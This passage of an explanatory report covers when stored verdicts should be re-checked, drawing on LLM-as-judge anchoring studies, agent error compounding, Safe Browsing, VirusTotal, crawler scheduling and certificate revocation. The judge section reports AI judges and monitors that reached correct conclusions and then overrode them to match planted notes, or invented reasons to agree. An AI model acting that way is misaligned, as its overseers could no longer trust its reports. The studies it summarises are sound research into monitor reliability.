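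Leaving near-certain facts unchecked is safe only if the program's estimates are accurate. When the researchers made it treat a confirmation and a contradiction alike, success fell by 13 points, the largest loss from any single change. When they removed the threshold for declining low-value checks, so that the program always ran the highest-ranked check within its budget, success fell by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping estimates accurate than for declining low-value checks.

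One of the researchers' examples shows how a method that delays checks can benefit from luck. A device's required fuse changed from short to long at step 641. The agent using the most-doubtful-first method had checked the fuse at step 503, when it was still short, and failed an order at step 720. The agent using ERRAND had put off checking the fuse, with a deadline of step 742. At step 690 it visited the same place to check something else and saw the new fuse, so it succeeded at step 722. Without that visit, the deadline would have come 20 steps too late.

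Unlike the agents in Nakayashiki's experiment, an agent using ERRAND's rule would doubt the discount ban more as time passed since the last evidence, no matter how firmly the memory was worded. But the value of a check also depends on how often the agent uses the fact, so a ban might seem unimportant until someone considers the banned action. The losses ℓ and *g* are also harder to estimate for a business decision than for a closed path. Wu and colleagues tested only simple facts that their agent received at the start, not memories that an agent writes for itself.

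## Language models that see an earlier verdict or their own earlier errors

A second check is most useful when it can catch the first one's errors. Suppose two checkers each err 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the second checker repeats the first verdict in 20% of cases and judges independently in the rest, both are wrong in 2.8%. Nobody has tested the Minab analysts for anchoring, but researchers can easily test a language model by comparing its answers with and without an earlier verdict shown.

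### How an old score gets into the prompt

Developers use language models as "judges" that score or approve other models' work. The judge receives a prompt with the task, the answer and a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a score or a verdict. In coding agents, a judge may rank candidate patches, select tools, or determine whether the agent should stop or ask for human review (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, *Bias in the Loop*, 2026). Monitors that classify messages work in much the same way.

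The judge sees an old verdict only if software puts it in the prompt, and software is often designed to do so. When an agent revises a rejected draft, the software may attach the draft's last score. It may also give the judge the label from a cheaper first screening or a note from a human reviewer.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. There were three conditions:

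- **No metadata.** The judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision framing.** The prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- **Prior score shown.** The prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The researchers chose the earlier score at random from scores below 4, so it contained no information about the text. The table compares the third condition with the first. The effect size *d* is the change in score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

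| Judge | Change in score | Effect size (*d*) | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
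| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell for every judge, and for all except Llama 3.1 8B the drop was larger than the choice of texts would easily explain. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and results may differ for newer ones.

It is less clear whether the earlier score itself lowered the new scores. The third condition also added an attempt number, so either could have caused the effect. In a closer analysis of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with revision framing and 4.36 with an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered the average about as much as one of 3.9. But on a summarisation task, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

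The effect was much weaker in code review, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 in the other three categories. Factual answers showed the largest drop even though they can also be checked, so a judge's ability to verify code by reading it does not seem to explain the difference. Each category had five texts, so the difference may partly reflect which texts the researchers used.

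A lower score is not necessarily a mistake, because nobody told the judges that the earlier scores were random, and a sensible person would also read a draft more warily after hearing that it had scored 2 last time. Testing whether old verdicts cause errors required cases with known answers.

### Old labels that block corrections

The 441 samples came from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labeled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

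GPT-4.1 re-checked the 222 errors. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Telling it that this was a re-evaluation, without showing the old label, made almost no difference (23.0% corrected).

For the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of them correctly on its own, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those. An old label can therefore create new errors as well as preserve existing ones.

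### Judges that can gather evidence

Those judges could only read, but an "agentic" judge can also run code, query a database or inspect the files that another agent produced. These abilities might be expected to protect it from a wrong note. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on about 980 completed tasks, including database changes, file sorting, web research and software repair. Automatic tests or other fixed checks determined whether each task had succeeded.

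Each judge assessed a task three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted as its answer. It then assessed the task three more times with a note that a domain expert had "determined with confidence" the opposite of that verdict. The percentages below are pooled over all tasks.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with it |
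|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Access to evidence therefore did not remove the bias. In one example, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked their fields and passed the work. With the note, it ran similar checks and again found that the records had been copied correctly, but it marked the work as failed and wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".

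Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classify the harmful reversals. In 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then overrode it to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree.

The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps. Brown and colleagues infer that asking a judge to look harder won't help. But the correlations are weak, at just over 0.2, and harder tasks may cause both longer investigations and more reversals.

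The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet examined failed tasks and marked which of seven to nine possible errors each contained. It marked 46% to 65% of the errors it had previously left unmarked when told they were present, and 22% to 24% when asked to check for them. In another comparison, the figure was 80% when the claim came from a domain expert and 38% when it came from an earlier AI judge. Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" reversed about one in ten correct verdicts across the four judges. A developer who must pass on an old verdict can therefore reduce its influence by phrasing it as a question.

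### Warnings, reasoning and locked evidence

Removing the old score from the prompt is the surest remedy, because the score then can't influence the judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the judge to disregard earlier scores. On a summarisation task with GPT-4.1, showing the metadata lowered the score by 0.46 with this instruction and by 0.43 without it. The instruction worked better on the messaging data, where GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed at 74.4% when the researchers supplied wrong labels for samples that the old classifier had got right. But for the classifier's real errors, showing the old label still reduced the share of them that GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7% to 22.5%.

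Brown and colleagues found that a one-line warning reduced harmful reversals by Sonnet from 18% to 5% (averaged differently from the table above). The warning also reduced helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. They wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so a general warning might do worse.

Asking the model to reason first did not reliably help. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately before scoring, the drop in scores with the metadata on the summarisation task grew from 0.43 to 0.63. Most of that increase came from higher scores without the metadata, and the score with it barely changed.

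In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had one language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. Five small open models judged which was better. With a plain prompt, all of the net change in verdicts went in the direction the labels favoured. When the researchers swapped the labels, verdicts barely moved towards the newly favoured paraphrase, which does not fit a simple preference for one label. These figures give only the direction of the changes, not their size.

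Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of style cues more clearly than the effect of labels. Under the plain prompt, padding one summary with redundant text or giving it a more confident tone moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it. When the judge had to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 8% to 14%. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give extra credit for an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency. This kind of reasoning made some models more susceptible to labels, but not others.

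Tapwal and colleagues' remedy makes the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, before it scores anything. The software then locks the notes, and the judge must score from them alone. This reduced the effect of padding and confident tone to between 0% and 2%. It also led the judges to call 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, which is the right answer for two paraphrases but may hide real differences in quality elsewhere. The researchers report no confidence intervals.

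### Small errors over many steps

An agent on a long task sees its own earlier verdicts too, because the record of its previous steps stays in the prompt. The usual calculation ignores this. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *t* steps all succeed is

P(all correct) = p^t

A model that is 99% accurate at each step completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. Its chance of making no errors drops below 50% after 69 steps, compared with about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

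Suppose now that each error raises the error rate for every later step. The 37% does not change, since a run without errors never meets the higher rate. The other 63% of runs get worse. If the error rate starts at *a* and each error adds *c* to it, the expected number of errors after *t* steps is

E(t) = (a/c) × ((1 + c)^t − 1)

The table uses *a* = 1% and *c* = 1 percentage point, so the first error doubles the rate.

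| Steps | Chance of no errors | Expected errors if independent | Expected errors if each adds one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 | 19 |

How much an error raises the total number of errors depends on how long its influence lasts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If the effect lasted only one step, an agent with a 1% error rate would have a 12% rate on the step after each error, and its expected number of errors over 100 steps would rise only from 1 to 1.12. An error adds much more to the total if it stays in view for the rest of the task.

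### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

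Accuracy could have fallen just because the prompt grew longer. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error did not count twice.

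With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone hardly affected them. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, in the largest models as well as the small ones. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

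Qwen3 models did not show the effect when "thinking" was switched on, a setting that makes them reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

Earlier verdicts can still influence reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's scores, for example, fell when Kapetanovic and colleagues showed it an old verdict. Judging an essay's quality leaves more room for an earlier opinion to count than calculating a running total, which is an exact operation.

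Asking models to re-verify their previous total helped some Gemma models in early turns, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The thinking models gained little and sometimes made arithmetic errors while verifying. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits tasks that depend only on the latest state.

Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from three benchmarks more realistic than adding numbers, and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They classified the runs by hand and looked only at failures, so the figures are only suggestive.

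### Whether agents recover

The calculation for 100 steps also assumes that one error ruins the task. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 61%.

Recent evidence mostly suggests that agents recover poorly from their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested an agent that used Qwen3-8B, a small model. The agent made errors in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and its recovery without help was limited. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. According to *Locating Hidden Failures*, software-engineering agents often miss their own mistakes but recover when the environment exposes them. Agents that operate a computer's screen tend to notice an error but stay stuck.

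Deleting failed steps from the prompt can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Clearing the record would leave no failed call to copy, but it would also remove the error message that explains what went wrong. The paper's method instead blocks the exact failed call and leaves the record in place. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) addresses errors that persist outside the prompt. If an agent has saved a wrong price in a database, deleting that step from its history leaves the wrong price in the database and removes a reason to fix it.

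### When to hide the earlier verdict

A judge that ignores an earlier verdict can discard good evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that code judges were more accurate when cues in the prompt favoured the right answer and less accurate when the cues did not. The value of showing a judge the earlier verdict depends on how often that verdict is right when the judge would otherwise disagree with it.

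The results of Brown and colleagues permit a rough answer. Their note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only where the judge had been wrong, which was 24% to 30% of the time. If *h* is the share of correct verdicts that a note reverses and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects, showing the note raises accuracy when it is right in more than

h / (h + b)

of disagreements. This comes to 25% for Sonnet, 34% for Qwen, 37% for Opus and 41% for GPT-OSS. Two equally accurate checkers who disagree on a yes-or-no question are each right half the time, so a genuine earlier verdict of that quality would have helped all four judges. The estimate assumes that judges react to real disagreements as they did to the planted notes. Some of the corrections were also luck: in 29% of them the judge merely deferred to a note that happened to be right, while in about a third the note prompted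 a useful new check.

The messaging data are also not enough to show that labels should be hidden. Without the old labels, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 samples correctly, slightly fewer than the classifier it was checking. When it was shown the wrong labels, it made 23 fewer corrections. Showing it the right labels might have added more than 23 correct classifications, but the researchers did not test this.

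Hiding the verdict makes most sense when the second check is meant to find errors in the first, or when someone will treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose a blind check would catch and repair 90% of an agent's errors, and showing it the agent's verdict would halve that share, much as the old labels roughly halved GPT-4.1's corrections. If the agent makes errors on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly would be 90% with the blind check and 58% with the check that sees the verdict.

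A blind check can still make use of the earlier verdict. The new judge can record its own verdict first, and a program can then combine the two. If the earlier checker is right 90% of the time, the new one is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the earlier verdict is 97% likely to be right when they agree and 69% likely when they differ. A disagreement can also trigger a third check. These percentages hold only if the new judge has not seen the earlier verdict, because otherwise it may agree by copying it.

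If the earlier checker had evidence that the new one lacks, such as the result of an unrepeatable test, it is better to pass on that evidence than the verdict. Hiding the verdict does not guarantee an independent check, because a second copy of the same model reading the same files may make the same mistake.

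## Lists of dangerous websites and files: how often to check again

Google Safe Browsing, the service behind Chrome's warnings about dangerous pages, assesses more than 10 billion web addresses and files a day, according to *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024). At that scale, even a quick check is worth skipping when a stored verdict is good enough, but a verdict can be out of date within minutes. A designer who can estimate how fast websites and files change and how much harm an error does can calculate when to check again.

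### The list on the user's device

Until March 2024, Chrome's standard protection hashed the address of each page the user opened and looked for a match in a list of known dangerous sites stored on the device. In this kind of check, described in Google's *Local List Mode*, the browser asks Google's server for confirmation only if it finds a match. It therefore re-verifies a "dangerous" label before acting on it, but never the "safe" label that every other page gets by default.

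According to Google (2024), Chrome updated its list of dangerous sites every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites exist for less than 10 minutes. Li and Bawa give the same figure for the "average malicious site".

Suppose a site is live for *D* minutes and the list updates every *T* minutes. If the site appears at a random moment between updates, the chance of an update while it is live is *D*/*T*. If sites are live for 10 minutes and the list updates every 30, at most one site in three is on the list while it is live. With hourly updates, the limit is one in six. The true share is lower because Google has to find a site before listing it. If that takes five minutes, the chance with 30-minute updates drops to one in six.

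Google's two wordings have different implications for long-lived sites. If 10 minutes is the average lifetime, the limit is one in three no matter how much lifetimes vary. If the figure describes only the majority of sites, the limit applies only to those sites, and a site that stayed up for a week could be on the list for nearly all of that time.

Li and Bawa expected real-time checks to block 25% more phishing attempts, in which a page imitates a real site to steal passwords. That is much less than the tripling that one site in three might suggest. Long-lived sites probably attract more visits each, and a real-time check still misses any site that Google has not found. The 25% was also the company's forecast, not a measurement.

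### A check at each visit

Chrome now checks most unfamiliar pages against a list on Google's server, which can include a site as soon as Google discovers it. Google's *Real Time Mode* sets out the procedure:

1. The browser hashes the page's address and shorter versions of it, such as the domain alone.
2. It looks for these hashes in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds one, it uses the older check against the local list of dangerous sites.
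3. Otherwise it looks for a recent answer from the server. Each stored answer has an expiry time, after which the browser deletes it.
4. If it has no valid answer, it sends the first four bytes of each hash to the server. The server returns the full hashes of all the dangerous pages it knows that begin with those bytes.
5. The browser compares them with its own full hashes and warns the user if one matches.

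Google describes this as a move from "allow-by-default" to "check-by-default". A page on neither list used to open without a further check, and now it gets one.

The procedure also limits what Google learns about people's browsing. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so many web addresses share each value. Chrome encrypts the bytes and sends them through a server run by another company, Fastly, which can see the user's internet address but cannot read the bytes. Google can then read the bytes without seeing the user's internet address. This protection depends on the two companies not combining their data.

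Some visits still rely on older information. The browser checks sites in the Global Cache only against the local list, even if attackers have taken them over. It also falls back on the local list when the server does not respond, so users on a company network that blocks Fastly's server still face the old delay. If the local list then shows a match but the browser cannot reach the server to confirm it, the procedure treats the page as safe. This keeps the web usable during a failure but weakens protection.

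In 2024 Google was also introducing a way for pages to load while the check was still running. This removes the wait, but a dangerous page may be open briefly before the check finishes.

### Antivirus verdicts after the first scan

The page at a web address can be harmless today and dangerous tomorrow. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) gives the example of an address that attackers use first for phishing and later for malware, so a scanner may be right to change its label. A file with a given hash, by contrast, always has the same contents, so if an antivirus program first calls it harmless and later malicious, one of the verdicts was usually wrong.

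VirusTotal is an online service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed 14,423 Windows program files that users had first submitted on 31 August 2018. They chose the files so that about half had a "malicious" verdict from at least one engine on the first day. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until the end of September 2019 and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

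The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. Of these changes, 68% were part of a reversal in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Engine updates accompanied 67% of all changes. Zhu and colleagues could not explain another 15%, in which the engine's version and update date stayed the same.

When all engines judged a file harmless on the first day, at least one later contradicted that verdict in 81% of cases, or about 27% if brief reversals are excluded.

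Waiting 50 days did not make the verdicts more settled across all engines. The share of files with no later changes from any engine was only 9.4% on the first day and was the same on day 50. For the five engines with the fewest changes, the share was 88% on the first day and 95% by day 77. But one of those five, Avast-Mobile, never changed a verdict because it called every file harmless. *Maat* (2020), a system for interpreting VirusTotal's results, also defines a scanner as stable if it keeps the same label 90% of the time on average, whether or not the label is correct.

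Combining engines worked better than waiting. The table shows the share of files whose overall verdict changed at least once during the study, by the number of engines required to flag a file as malicious.

| Engines required | Files whose overall verdict changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

With a threshold of two detections, one engine's brief error no longer changes the result for most files. With a threshold of 40 or 50, many malicious files probably have close to that number of detections, so a few changed verdicts can reclassify them. Of 93 research papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's verdicts, 50 used a threshold of one. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were nearly identical, so detections by two engines are not always independent.

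These figures describe engines from 2018 and 2019. Later collections are much larger but not necessarily better for measuring how long verdicts take to settle. *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed* (2023) analysed 328 million reports on 235 million files, an average of 1.4 per file. At least 60% of the files must therefore have had only one report, and a single report cannot show whether a verdict changed.

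Someone who looks up a file may also receive an old verdict, because VirusTotal does not rescan files for simple queries. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) examined 25 million reports returned by queries between December 2015 and May 2016, and some of the scans dated from 2006. Each report includes its scan date, so a program can set its own age limit and request a new scan when a report is too old.

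### The best time between checks

Regular checks involve two costs, the checks themselves and the harm from changes that happen between them. Let *c* be the cost of one check and *T* the number of days between checks, so checking costs *c*/*T* a day. Let *r* be the number of changes per day and *L* the daily loss while a change goes undetected. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so on average it goes undetected for *T*/2 days and costs *L*·*T*/2. Multiplying by the rate of changes and adding the cost of checking gives

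cost per day = c/T + r·L·T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + r·L/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (r·L))

Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1, an undetected change counts as a loss of 50 a day, and a change comes every 100 days on average (*r* = 0.01). The best interval between checks is then √(2/0.5) = 2 days.

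| Days between checks | Cost of checking per day | Loss from undetected changes per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.125 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 2.00 | 2.125 |

Rough estimates of *r* and *L* are often good enough. An interval half or twice as long as the best one adds only 25% to the total. Because of the square root, a designer who overestimates *r* or *L* by a factor of four will choose an interval half as long as the best one.

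The formula assumes that a check takes no time, always notices a change and corrects the label. Like the formula for stale labels, it assumes a constant rate of change and no reversals. It also assumes that two changes rarely occur between checks and that the loss grows steadily until the next check. The checks are evenly spaced, which is best when changes arrive at random, according to *Optimal robot scheduling for web search engines* (Coffman, Liu and Weber, 1998).

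Evenly spaced checks are weak against an attacker who knows the schedule. If a list updates every half hour, a site that opens just after an update and stays up for 10 minutes will be gone before the next one. Checks at random moments, averaging one every 30 minutes, would catch such a site 28% of the time, no matter when it opened. That is slightly worse than the 33% that even spacing achieves against an attacker who does not know the schedule.

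The formula also fails when things change very fast. The recommended number of checks keeps rising, but a result stays true for only 1/*r* days on average, so a check is worth at most *L*/*r*. If the thing in the example changed 60 times a day, each result would stay true for about 24 minutes on average. A check would then be worth at most 0.83 but cost 1, so it would be better not to check on a schedule at all.

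### When to check before use

Some stored labels do no harm until someone acts on them. A wrong "safe" label on a fake bank page, for example, matters only when a user visits the page. The decision then depends on that one use. Let *p* be the chance that the label is wrong and *H* the harm from acting on a wrong label. Acting without a check costs *p*·*H* on average, so a check that would reveal the error is worth making when

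p·H > c

The formula for stale labels gives the chance *p*, which rises with the label's age. The table applies the rule to a label that was certainly right when stored, with one change every 100 days on average and a loss of 1 per check.

| Harm from a wrong label | Check if the chance of error exceeds | Age at which a check is due |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5 days |
| 100 | 1% | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.4 hours |

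The same label can be recent enough for one purpose and too old for another. A single expiry time for all uses will either cause needless checks before harmless actions or allow dangerous actions based on outdated information.

According to Chrome's figures, Safe Browsing shows more than 3 million warnings a day, about one for every 3,300 items it assesses. As a rough illustration, suppose an unfamiliar page has that chance of being dangerous and a check delays it by a tenth of a second. The check is worthwhile if a user who falls for a dangerous page loses more than five or six minutes, and recovering from a stolen password usually takes much longer. The chance is presumably far lower for sites in the Global Cache, which is a reason to skip the server check for them.

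Checking each page when it is opened can also take fewer requests than updating a stored list frequently. A person who opens 100 unfamiliar pages in a day needs at most 100 checks, while a list that updated every minute would need 1,440 downloads and could still be a minute out of date.

A check that detects only a share *s* of the errors is worth making when *p*·*s*·*H* exceeds *c*. Repeating the method that produced a label may detect almost none of the errors that were there from the start, leaving *s* close to zero however great the potential harm. The rule also assumes that an agent that doesn't check will act on the label, whereas ERRAND's method of valuing checks includes the option of setting a doubtful fact aside.

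### Dividing a fixed number of checks

So far each item has had its own best interval, as if there were no limit on the total number of checks. But a search engine's crawler, the program that revisits web pages to update the engine's stored copies, can make only a limited number of visits a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, proved that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change never keeps more copies up to date, on average over time, than visiting every page equally often. Their paper was published in 2000, and a journal version followed in 2003.

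They explain the result with an example of two pages. The fast page changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day, and the slow page changes once a day. The crawler does not know exactly when either page changes and can make one visit a day.

If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a 1/2 chance that the page has already changed. In that case the new copy stays correct for the remaining half of the day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day. If it visits the fast page in the middle of one of its nine periods, there is again a 1/2 chance that the page has changed, but the new copy stays correct for only 1/18 of a day. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, one ninth of the gain from visiting the slow page.

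| Visits per day | Best number for the fast page | Best number for the slow page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

If the crawler can make only a few visits, it should skip the fast page. With ten visits, it should visit the fast page more often than the slow one, but fewer than the nine times that would match its rate of change. The best split gains 0.57 days of accuracy, compared with 0.56 for five visits each and 0.50 for nine visits to the fast page and one to the slow page.

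The same pattern appears when pages change at random times. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a crawler can make five visits a day in total, the best split is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested whether real pages change at random by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. The times between changes fitted the random model well for pages that changed every ten days on average. The study could not test the model for the fastest pages, because daily visits can detect at most one change a day.

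How often to check also depends on whether harm grows the longer a copy stays out of date. The calculation above treats a copy that is a minute out of date as just as wrong as one that is a week out of date. When Cho and Garcia-Molina instead minimised the average time since a copy had become outdated, the best visit rates for the five pages rose slightly with the rate of change, from 0.84 visits a day for the slowest to 1.09 for the fastest.

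Weighting by harm can reverse the choice between the two pages. If an outdated copy of the fast page did more than nine times as much harm as an outdated copy of the other, the single daily visit should go to the fast page. *Crawling the Web* (Cho, 2001) gives an example with six pages and six visits a day. A page that changes three times a day gets no visits if its weight is 1, but a page that changes equally often and has a weight of 2 gets 1.62 visits a day, more than any other page.

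Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, found an exact solution for any number of pages and any weights, assuming that visits come at random times. If a page has weight *w* and changes at rate *r*, its best number of visits is

visits = √(w·r/k) − r

where *k* is the value that makes all the visits add up to the budget. A page gets no visits if *w*/*r* is at or below *k*. The table applies this to the page that changes nine times a day and the page that changes once.

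| Harm from an outdated fast page, relative to the slow one | 1 visit a day: fast / slow | 10 visits a day: fast / slow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 / 1 | 6 / 4 |
| 4 times | 0.4 / 0.6 | 8.1 / 1.9 |
| 20 times | 1 / 0 | 9.6 / 0.4 |

A high rate of change is therefore not by itself a reason to check an item more often or to neglect it. If an item changes too fast to track but an error would be serious, it may be better to check it before each use.

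The weight should reflect actual use as well as importance. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* proposes a measure of "embarrassment", which counts how often a user clicks on a search result and finds it is wrong, so an outdated copy that nobody opens adds nothing.

A crawler can use its visits better if it receives signals about which pages have changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the crawler model to signals that are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10% of pages have changed since the last visit, and a signal arrives for 80% of those and 5% of the others. A page with a signal then has a 64% chance of having changed, and a page without one has a 2% chance. Most visits should go to pages with a signal, but a crawler that visited only those would miss one changed page in five.

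## Web certificates and login sessions: expiry dates and event triggers

Chrome now checks most unfamiliar pages against Google's list of dangerous sites at each visit instead of relying on a stored list. Web certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a web address, are moving away from checks at each visit. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of certificates, has shut down the service that answered those checks, and the industry is making certificates expire sooner instead. Some login systems have extended their expiry times because they can cut off access when they detect a change.

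### A certificate from check to use

An encrypted website has two linked keys. The private key stays on its server, and the public key goes to visitors' browsers. A browser needs to know that the public key it receives belongs to the site and not to someone intercepting the connection. A certificate provides that link in four steps:

1. The site's owner sends the public key and the domain name to a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers accept as an issuer.
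2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to place a particular file on the site.
3. The authority signs a certificate that names the domain, the key and an expiry date.
4. At each visit, the browser checks the signature, name and dates, and the server proves that it holds the private key.

The browser never repeats the second step, so it relies on a stored classification. The signature ties that classification to one key and one name, much as a hash ties an approval to one file. But an owner can sell the domain and keep the old key, or a thief can copy the key. The authority's original check may also have been wrong. In each case, someone who can divert a visitor's connection can imitate the site without causing a warning.

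The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for web certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes certificates as "representations of a point in time state of reality" that become less likely to be accurate over time. The formula for stale labels is based on the same reasoning.

### Why early cancellation works poorly

An authority can revoke a certificate, cancelling it before it expires. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, it must do so within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised the private key, and within five days for faults such as inaccurate information. A key theft that nobody notices won't be reported, so it won't trigger revocation. Authorities don't always meet the deadlines, according to the ballot, and some problematic certificates are never revoked.

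Even a prompt revocation protects only visitors whose browsers detect it. A browser can download a revocation list, a file listing the certificates an authority has cancelled. These lists grow with the number of certificates, and a stored copy may be older than the latest revocation.

Alternatively, the browser can ask the authority about a single certificate when the user opens a page, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The answer can be more recent, but a page that loads content from dozens of domains may need dozens of answers. The authority also learns which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Aas (*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025) gives this privacy risk as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

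Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only as lists. An outdated list does less harm here than in Safe Browsing, because a stolen key can remain useful for weeks, far longer than most dangerous sites exist.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check gets no answer, a system *fails open* if it proceeds as though the check had succeeded, and *fails closed* if it does not proceed.

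A browser that fails open gives little protection against a deliberate attack, because someone who can divert a visitor's connection to a fake site can often block the status request as well. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, concluded that online checks were "not making anyone more secure", because browsers either skipped them or ran them in a way that had no security benefit.

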